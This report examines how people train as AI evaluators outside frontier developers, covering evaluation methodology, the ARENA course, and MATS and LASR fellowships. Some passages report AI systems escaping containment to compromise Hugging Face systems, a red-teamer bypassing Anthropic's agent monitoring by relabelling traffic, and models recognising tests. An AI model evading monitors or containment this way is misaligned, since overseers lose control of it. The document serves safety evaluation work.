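# Training pipelines for AI evaluators outside frontier developers

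## What outside evaluators do and how people enter the work

AI evaluators test models to find out what they can do and how they tend to behave. Some work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outside evaluators do similar work for either safety institutes or third-party testers. Safety institutes are government bodies that test frontier models, and the largest is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Third-party testers are non-governmental organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. This report examines whether people can learn to test frontier models without having worked for the companies that make them, and whether they stay outside those companies once they have learned.

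Lawmakers and companies have recently promised much more outside testing. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them are developers' own staff or contractors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026).

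### An evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation starts from a decision that somebody has to make. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a decision-maker who must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and who fears that it would help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The paper then narrows the threat model, the account of who might do what harm and how. The attackers are insiders who can already program and already know the site, so the system's help with either would change little. They lack the skill of lateral movement, which means getting from one machine in a network to other, more important ones. The system therefore reaches the danger threshold if it can write code that moves through the network and, with high probability, evades standard security products. Experts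 should agree on that threshold at the design stage, because a dispute over it after the results are in does far more damage.

This step needs someone who knows how real attacks unfold and where attackers get stuck, which security professionals are more likely to know than machine-learning engineers. Detailed risk modelling also often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and paths to harm, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing.

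The evaluator then builds the task, for example a mock company network with a short piece of text, the "flag", hidden on a server deep inside it. The model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, and succeeds if it submits the flag. Security competitions use this format, and the institute uses it extensively. If the task's solution was in the model's training data, the model may succeed from memory alone, and if it can search the web, it may look up a published weakness instead of finding one. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet. Building these tasks takes skills in software engineering and security, including containing the agent under test. Containment failed in 2026, when OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test and compromised the production systems of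 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A success rate is hard to interpret without a human baseline, so the evaluator gives people the same tasks. According to the institute's staff, this involves deciding whether participants may use the internet, how long they have, what they earn for doing well, and how much they should know. In the running example, the natural participants are software developers without security training, with professional penetration testers showing the upper end of human performance. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that invited proposals for new evaluations in early 2025, also often wanted figures for both professionals and novices. Psychologists who have run experiments on people are better prepared for this work than most programmers.

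Elicitation means getting the model to show its full ability. The evaluator rewrites prompts, adjusts settings, adds tools, tries to get past the model's refusals and sometimes trains the model further. Too little of this work makes the final score understate what a determined attacker could get from the model, while tuning on the same tasks that produce the score makes it overstate that. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, addresses this in *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and what usually matters is the absolute number of tasks available for tuning. Elicitation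 requires machine-learning engineering skills and a feel for models that comes mostly from spending hours working with them.

Scoring is easy when there is a flag to capture, but a pass or fail doesn't show how close the model came, so the evaluator can award partial credit for milestones such as stealing a password or reaching a second machine. Written answers are harder to score and require the skill of a good examiner. A domain expert usually writes a marking scheme, a second model applies it, and the evaluator checks a sample of its marks against human ones.

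Evaluators then have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. If the model found a solution file that the evaluator left in the test environment, its score is too high. A failure is poor evidence about the model's ability if it refused the task or misread the instructions. The International Network also warns of faulty serving, where a provider runs the model in a degraded form, and of models whose reasoning includes statements that they are probably in a test. Automated scanners help with thousands of transcripts, but evaluators also need to check them against human judgement. Reading transcripts is probably the step that a written guide teaches least well.

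A result that has passed every other check can still fail on its statistics. Suppose the model captures the flag in 30 of 90 attempts, ten at each of the nine held-back tasks. If all 90 attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 90), about 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 24% to 43%. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all ten always have the same outcome, the evaluator has only nine independent observations. The standard error is then √(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 9), about 16 points, and the interval runs from roughly 3% to 64%. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, analysed results from 22 frontier models using generalised linear mixed models, a form of regression that can treat differences between test items as a separate source of variation. The choice of headline figure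 also matters. A model with a one-in-three chance on each independent attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in ten, since 1 − (⅔)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98, and this is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed.

The last step is the report, though it is good practice to draft much of it before testing. The AI Security Institute drafts and reviews its reports before the model arrives, including the general form of the claims it expects to make, so that little remains to argue over when a release is days away. Because results vary with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends disclosing those limits instead of presenting a score as a full measure of risk. The writer must be able to tell an official whether the model crossed the threshold and recognise when the evidence cannot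 settle the question.

Hardly anyone has all these skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that an organisation lacking some of the necessary expertise should subcontract, and expects this to be common in the near to medium term. The term "evaluator" therefore refers to members of a team with different skills as much as to a single trade. A newcomer usually arrives with one or two of the skills and has to learn enough of the others to work with people who have them.

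### What a trainee can practise on public models

Most of the sequence needs no privileged access. Anyone can write a threat model, build a mock network, recruit human participants, score transcripts and compute intervals using publicly available models. Trainees can practise more invasive elicitation, such as further training or removing safeguards, on models whose weights are free to download. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that developers can often make an evaluation "model neutral", so they don't need access to the particular model it will be run on. This is harder when the elicitation must be closely tailored to one model.

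Access matters more in real tests. For high-quality work on an unreleased model, the AI Security Institute considers it important to have a "helpful-only" version (one not trained to refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further, and regular technical talks with the developer's staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that pre-deployment tests typically require only ordinary query access to the final version. These positions differ mainly on further training, since a developer can offer a helpful-only version through the same kind of access. Testers often get less than they want. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, names METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre as lacking the time and access for rigorous work.

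A newer kind of assessment takes place inside the developer, and public models are a poor substitute for the internal systems it examines. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting, for example, relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR reported that some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators need expertise comparable to that of senior alignment researchers to judge whether today's alignment methods will work on the next models. People can learn most of dangerous capability evaluation without working at a developer, but former employees start with a real advantage in inspecting training runs and internal safeguards.

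Written guidance also becomes scarce at about the same point. The International Network's advice covers only existing automated tests, which it expects to be among the first that new testers run. It doesn't cover how to build a test, agent tests, propensity evaluations (tests of how a model tends to behave), or studies of how much a model helps a human user. Newcomers need a teacher or a colleague to learn much of this.

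### Three tests of "outside"

People use "outside" in three senses. It can mean that an evaluator learned the work somewhere other than at a frontier developer, that no developer employs her now, or that her next job is unlikely to be at one. The plain term "outside evaluator" has only the second sense.

The training test matters because training can shape habits of thought. Kalkar and colleagues discuss the concern that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and share the same ideas about which risks matter, so both may overlook the same things. The test is hard to apply to some trainees, such as those who spend three months under a mentor employed by a developer but are never on that developer's payroll.

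An evaluator's current employer decides what she works on and has a large say in what she publishes. But working outside a developer does not guarantee independence. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that a testing organization that depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to keep them happy.

An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may soften her findings about it. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before such moves, as already used in nuclear regulation, banking supervision and auditing, but they concede that these restrict careers and could make recruitment harder. They also think a blanket ban on people with past ties to developers is impractical because so few people have the expertise. Nobody can know an evaluator's next job in advance, so the nearest substitute is a record of where earlier people in the same position went.

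Two invented evaluators, Ana and Ben, would both be included in a count of outside evaluators taken today, but they pass different tests. Ana tests the security of banks. She takes a short course on AI safety, does a fellowship with a university researcher and joins a third-party tester, where she evaluates models for two years. Most of her colleagues who have left went to developers, and she is already talking to one. She passes the training test and the current-employer test but probably fails the next-employer test. Ben spent four years on a developer's own evaluation team before moving to a safety institute, where he plans to stay until he retires. He fails the training test and passes the other two. He may also still hold shares in his old company. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that former employees of a private firm can find their shares hard to sell at short notice.

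### Four routes into the work

Ana and Ben don't need a licence to do the job, since neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, according to Kalkar and colleagues. There are four main routes into the work. A short intensive course, such as the five-week ARENA, suits someone who can already program and is comfortable with mathematics but has little experience of AI safety. A mentored research fellowship usually takes about three months full time, sometimes with an extension, and tends to attract recent graduates, doctoral students and engineers with some research or technical work to show. University teaching ranges from a module or diploma of a few months to a doctorate of several years, and its students include both working professionals and people starting their careers. Employment at a safety institute or third-party tester has no fixed length, and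 recruits typically already have a marketable skill, in software, security or biology for instance, and learn evaluation on the job. Many people combine routes, as Ana did, so the same person can count as a success for two programmes.

### What the programmes count

Most training programmes that publish results report how many graduates are "working in AI safety". That category includes the safety teams inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as people who study the inner workings of models, write policy or run organisations, and who may never have evaluated anything. Few programmes count evaluators. Programmes across the field commonly list destinations together. For example, GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, from a research centre that trains people in AI governance, names Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute in one sentence as places its alumni went.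 The list fairly describes a governance programme's reach, but it gives no number for any of the three.

If 80 of a programme's 100 graduates work in AI safety, the programme would publish the same 80% whether five or 50 of them were outside evaluators. The rest could be at developers or doing other research or policy work. Job titles do not always show who does evaluations, because a "research engineer" at a safety institute may run evaluations all day or may maintain the computers they run on. A survey of alumni also covers only those who reply, and it records where they were on one date, when someone like Ana would still have been at the tester.

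## ARENA, a five-week course with one week on evaluations

The short course that Ana took could have been ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety research. It runs at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers and training programmes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds it. ARENA said after its second run that its curriculum originated in a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and a bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The eighth run, ARENA 8.0, lasted from 25 May to 26 June 2026.

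### Selection and timetable

ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, up from about 370 for the seventh. Selection included a coding test and interviews, and took about five weeks from the closing date to the final decisions. ARENA's report lists 30 offers in one place and 35 selected people in another. Of those accepted, 27 people started, about one for every 21 applications, and 26 finished.

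The selectors look for people who have technical aptitude, particularly in Python, and are likely to go into AI safety rather than general AI development. The second criterion does not distinguish future outside evaluators from future members of a developer's safety team.

Twelve of the 26 held a doctorate or were studying for one, in fields including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Eight came from AI safety work or fellowships. Only one was a cybersecurity practitioner, although knowledge of how attacks unfold is among the scarcer skills in evaluation. ARENA doesn't describe itself as a true entry-level programme, and a complete beginner would probably fail the coding test.

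One of the five weeks in the timetable covers evaluations. The last two columns show how long participants thought they would have needed to learn each week's material on their own, and how many named it as their favourite part.

| Dates (2026) | Subject | Estimated self-study time | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–29 May | Neural network fundamentals (optional) | 2.6 weeks | 5 |
| 1–5 June | Transformers and interpretability (how models work inside) | 2.4 weeks | 9 |
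| 8–12 June | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 3.3 weeks | 8 |
| 15–19 June | Evaluations of language models | 1.3 weeks | 1 |
| 22–26 June | Final projects and careers advice | – | 3 |

A typical day starts with a lecture, after which participants work through programming exercises in pairs and ask a teaching assistant for help over Slack when they get stuck. Every evening they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair them with people they work well with. Many participants thought pair programming was the best way to learn this material, but it divided opinion more than any other part of the course. Around ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, most often for going too fast.

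Some of the teachers work for developers. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and was a teaching assistant in this run, is at Google DeepMind, as are two of the guest speakers, and another speaker came from Meta. UK AISI, Apollo Research and the MATS fellowship also supplied speakers. For the evaluations week, however, ARENA listed only speakers from outside the developers, in this run and in ARENA 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0. They came from Apollo Research, UK AISI and Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit. ARENA's graduates therefore pass the training test fairly comfortably, since they have much less exposure to developers than they would in three months under a developer's mentor.

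### The evaluations week, step by step

The evaluations chapter has five sets of exercises, on evaluation design, dataset generation, Inspect, agents and AI control, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026). Anyone can work through the material online for free without attending the course.

The week begins with threat modelling. A pair of participants testing whether a model tends to seek power, for example, would first write down how that tendency could lead to harm, then define it narrowly enough that two people reading the same answer would agree on whether it shows the tendency. A suitable question might describe an assistant that still has administrator rights after finishing a job, and ask whether it should hand them back or quietly keep them. Multiple-choice questions suit a propensity evaluation like this one better than they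 suit most dangerous capability evaluations.

Writing hundreds of such questions by hand is slow, so participants build a program that has a language model write them. They give the model a few good examples and a fixed format. A model then grades the new questions against a marking scheme, and the program discards the weak ones. The approach follows an influential earlier paper that produced 154 benchmarks this way. *An opinionated evals reading list*, from Apollo Research, notes that the paper used an early Claude model and that its data are not very high quality. It recommends ARENA's exercises, among other work, for a better method, and discloses that Apollo was involved in them. Participants still need to read a sample of the questions themselves, because a model can easily produce 50 versions of one scenario or make the "safe" answer obvious.

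They then run the questions in Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. JJ Allaire, the founder of the software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical with the institute (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions, a "solver" that determines how the model answers them, and a scorer that marks the result. Participants can keep the dataset and scorer fixed while they change the solver, for example by having the model criticise its first answer before it gives a final one. If the score changes, the new procedure is the likely cause. ARENA rebuilt its agent exercises around Inspect for the sixth run because it had come to see the library as the industry standard, so participants practise on a tool they may well use at work.

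In the next exercise, participants build an agent that plays a Wikipedia game, in which the player has to get from one article to another using only the links on each page. A language model cannot do this by itself, so participants write the surrounding code, or scaffolding. This code shows the model the current page, follows the link it chooses and returns the new page, repeating this until the model reaches the target or runs out of moves. Participants then try two elicitation methods. With ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before each action, and with reflexion, it reviews what went wrong and uses the lesson in its next attempt. Participants learn to be suspicious of a low score, because an agent that fails with simple scaffolding may succeed with better scaffolding.

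The exercises on AI control were new in 2026. They cover safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its users, and participants received them well. ARENA says another new chapter, on alignment science, has exercises on "investigator agents" and emergent misalignment. These are also relevant to propensity evaluation.

Participants can do all of this with publicly available models. *AI safety evaluations with Inspect*, by Farlow and Sadhani, discusses a project Sadhani did for the course, an attempt to replicate published findings on the capabilities of frontier models. But ARENA's list of topics leaves out parts of the work, including recruiting people for a human baseline, containing a dangerous agent and writing a report that an official can act on. Participants in the eighth run also found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks, and wanted quicker feedback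 on whether they were on track. Such feedback may be hard to provide because a poor set of questions still runs and produces a score, whereas participants can see whether a reinforcement learning agent has learned its task.

### What the surveys can show

ARENA surveyed all 26 participants before the first day and again on the last. On a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), average confidence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3, and in designing them from 5.0 to 8.1. Earlier runs produced similar results.

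| Run | Participants | Confidence in evaluations | Confidence in evaluation design | Self-study estimate | Favourite of | Confirmed full-time AI safety jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, Apr–May 2025 | 28 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 9.0 | 1.3 weeks | 3 | 8 |
| ARENA 6.0, Sep–Oct 2025 | 27 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 5.2 → 8.7 | 1.5 weeks | 1 | 4 |
| ARENA 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 6.4 → 9.3 | 1.6 weeks | 4 | none reported |
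| ARENA 8.0, May–Jun 2026 | 26 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 | 1.3 weeks | 1 | 6 |

Participants very likely learned something from a week of full-time exercises, and the ratings are good evidence that they felt much more capable afterwards. The ratings are weak evidence of how much participants' skills improved, because ARENA reports no skills test at the end of the course and no results for similar people who didn't attend.

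Self-ratings from the start and end of the course are hard to compare because learning about a subject changes how people use the scale. Suppose a participant rates herself 4 at the start and 7 at the end, but by then realizes that she started at 2. The survey records a gain of 3 points when she would now call it 5. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 thought their ratings had understated their progress for this reason. If participants instead rate themselves too low at the start, the recorded gain is too large. When ARENA asked the latest cohort, most thought their first ratings had been about right, a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and two said they had overestimated. That cohort's recorded gain is therefore more likely to be too large than too small.

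Comparisons between cohorts are also unreliable. ARENA attributes the latest cohort's low starting scores to its many doctoral students from other fields, who were especially aware of what they didn't know. If that is right, the ratings partly reflect how modest participants are about their skills.

The participants' comments are another reason for caution. They rated their confidence in designing evaluations at 8.1 on average, yet some wanted clearer guidance on what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Someone unsure about those things can build an evaluation that runs but may not know whether to trust the result.

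A better measure could be inexpensive. ARENA turned away more than 500 applicants for the eighth run. It could give its graduates and the applicants who narrowly missed a place the same short task, such as finding the faults in a badly designed evaluation. Someone could then mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The two groups would still differ somewhat because the selectors preferred one, but the comparison would be more informative than self-ratings.

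The surveys are more useful where the same people compare different parts of the course, because a participant's modesty presumably affects their answers about every part. The evaluations week does poorly in these comparisons. Participants thought they could have learned its content alone in 1.3 weeks, which implies that the course saved them about a day and a half. That was the lowest estimate in the curriculum, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Only nine of 110 participants across the four runs chose evaluations as their favourite part. After the fifth run, ARENA listed the evaluations section among the things to improve, for the same reason, and a year later the self-study estimate was again 1.3 weeks.

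This is encouraging for anyone who wants more outside evaluators, because it suggests that motivated programmers can learn the basics from free material without a developer's help. But it could also mean that the week teaches mostly the easier parts of the job. The estimates also assume that people would actually do the work on their own. One participant said the main benefit of the course was the structure and motivation to get through the material.

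### A worked example on statistical error

A hypothetical example shows why the participants' request for more statistics matters. An evaluator gives the same 200 questions to two models. Model A answers 124 correctly (62%), and model B answers 136 (68%). She wants to know whether B is better at questions of this kind or scored higher on these 200 by chance.

The simplest method treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples of questions. The standard error of the difference is then

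√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 points. The gap is 6 points, so the interval runs from roughly −3 to +15, and the evaluator cannot rule out that A is the better model. To bring the margin down to 6 points by this method, she would need about 480 questions.

But both models answered the same questions, and the method ignores this. Some questions are easy for both and some are hard for both, and neither sort helps to tell the models apart. Suppose the evaluator goes through the results question by question and finds that both models were right on 118 and both were wrong on 58. That leaves 24 questions on which they differed, of which B alone got 18 right and A alone got six. The gap is still (18 − 6) ÷ 200, or 6 points, but its standard error is now

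√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.024.

The margin falls to just under 5 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 11. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. The same answers, which looked inconclusive before, are now fairly good evidence that B is better.

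The evaluator gains more from the comparison when the models agree on more questions. If they had differed on 80 questions, with B alone right on 46 and A alone right on 34, the scores would again be 68% and 62%, but the margin of error would be almost 9 points and the comparison would hardly help. It usually does help, because the same questions are often hard for different models, and it requires only that the evaluator has kept the individual answers as well as the totals.

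Neither calculation accounts for a poor set of questions. If a language model wrote the questions as ten variations on each of 20 scenarios, both margins are too narrow, for the same reason as with repeated attempts at one task.

### Where participants stood at the end

On the last day of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. All six had their offers before the course began, so ARENA did not get them the jobs, though it may have prepared them for the work. Six more were in hiring processes, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA. Another eight were applying for AI safety roles, and five planned to. The remaining participant intended to work where AI safety and biosecurity overlap, which may well involve dangerous capability evaluations.

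Results from the earlier runs look similar. Eight participants in ARENA 5.0 had confirmed positions, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students, and most already held them when they arrived. At the end of ARENA 6.0, four participants had confirmed jobs, and another had found a part-time role and credited the course for it. After ARENA 7.0, four participants were in hiring processes, one of them because of the course. Across the four runs, 18 of 110 participants finished with a confirmed full-time position. Participants attributed one part-time job and at least five hiring processes to ARENA.

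A survey on the last day will miss most of the effect on careers, since people who start applying during a course are unlikely to have an offer before it ends. The survey also doesn't show how many of the 18 jobs involve evaluating models.

ARENA's reports on these runs end at the final day, and later information about the participants is patchy. Liza Tennant, who took the course in spring 2025, returned as a speaker that September, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of AI safety programmes, counts seven links between ARENA and MATS, which seem to be people who did both. Those who did ARENA first went on to further training at MATS.

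## MATS and LASR Labs, where trainees do research under a mentor

Unlike ARENA's participants, who work through exercises with known solutions, trainees in a research fellowship spend months on an open question with an experienced researcher. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a US non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, has trained more than 520 researchers this way since late 2021. It planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, for summer 2026.

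### Twelve weeks on one project

The summer programme ran from June to August. MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and also covered housing, meals and travel. The autumn cohort, which began on 28 September, lasts ten weeks. For the 12-week winter 2027 cohort, MATS has raised the stipend from $5,000 to $6,400 a month and offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks. The computing money matters to evaluators because each attempt by an agent costs money, and careful elicitation takes many attempts.

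MATS groups its mentors into "streams", each with its own research agenda, and how much say fellows have over their topic depends on the stream. Asymmetric Security, a company that responds to cyberattacks, assigns the direction of a project and lets fellows decide how to carry it out. Other mentors propose several ideas and are open to counter-proposals. The stream with the most mentors from AI developers starts with a pitch session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere present projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some of them out, and from the second week they work under the researcher who pitched the project they get. Mentors nearly always set the range of topics, even when the fellow makes the final choice.

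According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, but MATS's *Neev Parikh* page, which describes a stream led by a METR researcher, lists half an hour. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who comments on research plans, helps with stalled projects and gives career advice.

Fellows write a research plan partway through and present a poster at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, and about 75% of fellows continue into it. In its guide for applicants, MATS (2026) estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Reviewers assess the plan and poster without knowing whose work they are, but the decision on the extension also depends on the mentor's endorsement. A fellow whose mentor works for a developer therefore needs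 that mentor's endorsement to stay.

### What fellows evaluate

Fellows from MATS and from Anthropic's own fellowship tested whether AI agents could steal money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, was a co-author. The team built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. To rule out the possibility that models were recalling known attacks, the team looked separately at contracts exploited after March 2025, the latest cutoff date of the models' training data. MATS reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 developed exploits worth a total of $4.6 million on those contracts.

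Every contract in the benchmark had a known vulnerability, so this figure doesn't show how an agent would do against ordinary contracts. The team therefore also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, in simulation, against 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Both agents found two new vulnerabilities and produced exploits worth $3,694. GPT-5's run cost $3,476 in fees, leaving a profit of $218, which shows that an agent could attack contracts at a profit in late 2025, if barely. The run also cost less than a third of one summer fellow's computing budget, so a trainee could afford to repeat this kind of test on a newer model.

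An official can compare a result in dollars directly with the cost of an attack, which isn't possible with a success rate. But if a few large contracts make up most of the total, the figure depends heavily on which contracts the evaluator happened to include.

Other mentors offer evaluation projects closer to what outside evaluators do. The UK AISI Alignment Red Team, which tests models for several developers before release, proposes projects on making propensity evaluations more realistic and on measuring whether models can tell they are being tested. Megan Kinniment of METR suggests tests in which an agent could sabotage a product and evade monitoring, according to MATS's *Megan Kinniment* page. METR also measures models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. METR plots time horizons against models' release dates, and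 one idea from Kinniment's colleague Parikh is for a fellow to plot them against the computing power behind each model instead.

David Peinador Veiga supervises evaluations in biology and chemistry at Lila Sciences, a company that combines scientific AI models with automated laboratories. His MATS stream, *LILA (David Peinador Veiga)*, includes the problem of how to grade an answer when nobody knows the right one, as happens when a model produces new science. A fellow might look for ways to detect that a model has moved beyond its training data, and then ask whether that should trigger extra safety checks. Fellows are unlikely to get access to Lila's internal systems, but they can consult its scientists and build on open-source software. MATS fellows can also use Asymmetric Security's non-public data from real cyber incidents to build more realistic benchmarks for defensive work.

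### Who employs the mentors

MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among its mentors' employers, followed by UK AISI and a range of non-profits. Some developers' employees have trained many fellows. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, has worked with about 60. But MATS chooses its mentors, and it has had plenty of candidates. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to admit 80.

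The table counts three partly overlapping groups. The analysis *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* names 25 summer 2026 streams, and the first group is the seven whose employer is clear from the stream's name or MATS's own pages. The second is five mentors and teams from 2026 who list evaluations among their subjects. The third is the nine supervisors whom LASR Labs, a London fellowship, names for its current and previous cohorts.

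| Employer | MATS streams, summer 2026 | MATS evaluation mentors and teams | LASR supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Developer and another institution | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Government | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Third-party tester | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Other non-profit | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Other company | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first column understates the developers' role because its one developer stream is a joint Anthropic and OpenAI "megastream" with many mentors. It also leaves out universities because academics such as Peter Henderson and He He lead streams under their own names. The LASR column is the most complete. Four of its nine supervisors work at a developer.

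The second column suggests that evaluation depends less on developers than the rest of the programme does. None of the five works for a frontier developer, although Lila trains its own scientific models. But five is a small number, and a separate analysis of the summer cohort classes 11 of 34 streams as dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic's researchers also supervise evaluations, as in the smart-contract project.

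A fellow can therefore learn evaluation at MATS entirely from people outside the frontier developers, but she isn't guaranteed to. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 applicants who accepted a summer place, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The fullest account of how MATS selects fellows is *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It uses anonymised records of applicants and of mentors' ratings from several cohorts and makes recommendations for the next one, so someone at MATS or close to it very probably wrote it. But it is on a general web-hosting service, with no named author and no endorsement from MATS. Its technical notes mention a settings file for Anthropic's coding assistant, which suggests that an AI model did part of the work.

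The figures fit what MATS has published about the size of the cohort and are probably genuine. The written summaries are less reliable than the tables beside them, and several contradict those tables. According to one summary, streams working on AI control strongly mark down mathematical ability, but the table shows a small effect in the opposite direction.

| Stage reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
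|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Had an interview, test or other serious consideration | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

These counts come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second, a language model scored the remaining applicants' materials against a set of criteria, which removed about 60% of them. In the third, applicants chose particular streams, and each stream reviewed its candidates and ranked the ones it wanted. The final offer rate was about the same as ARENA's.

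For the empirical track, which attracted three-quarters of applicants, the second stage combined the marks into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams' research, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The score runs from 0 to 4.

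Suppose Ana, the invented bank security tester, applies. She gets 4 out of 4 for software engineering, 3 for soft skills, and 2 each for research skills, machine-learning engineering and mathematics. Her experience counts as adjacent.

- Research: 0.50 × 2 × 0.85 = 0.85
- Technical execution: 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 2 = 2.6, and 0.35 × 2.6 = 0.91
- Soft skills: 0.15 × 3 = 0.45

Ana's total is 2.21. It would be 2.36 with direct experience and 1.96 with distant experience. A doctoral student with adjacent experience who gets 4 for research skills and 2 for everything else scores 2.70. An extra mark for research skills would add 0.425 to either total, four times as much as an extra mark for software engineering. There is no separate mark for Ana's knowledge of how attackers get into a bank, though an evaluation team may badly need it. That knowledge can help her only indirectly, for example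 if the marker treats it as relevant experience.

Someone at MATS chose these weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with the weights that would best have predicted which applicants the streams ranked. Research skills would rise to 0.57 and mathematics from 0.07 to 0.23, while machine-learning engineering would fall from 0.175 to zero. The new weights would have predicted only slightly better, by a difference within the margin of error.

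The score worked reasonably well as a filter. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* finds that, across the whole empirical pool, a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure overstates how well the score predicts rankings, because applicants with low scores rarely reached a stream that could rank them. Among applicants who did reach the streams, the figure is 68%.

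The score was less suited to evaluation. In the 11 streams on dangerous capability evaluations, research skills had almost no bearing on whom the mentors ranked, according to *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. In interpretability, research skills mattered a great deal, and mathematics mattered even more. All these applicants had passed a filter that rewarded research skills, which makes any remaining effect harder to see, but that was equally true in interpretability. MATS may therefore have rejected people whom evaluation mentors would have wanted, because of weaker research skills to which those mentors gave little weight. The evidence is limited, since only 60 of the 699 applicants to these streams appeared on a ranked list and many lacked a full set of marks.

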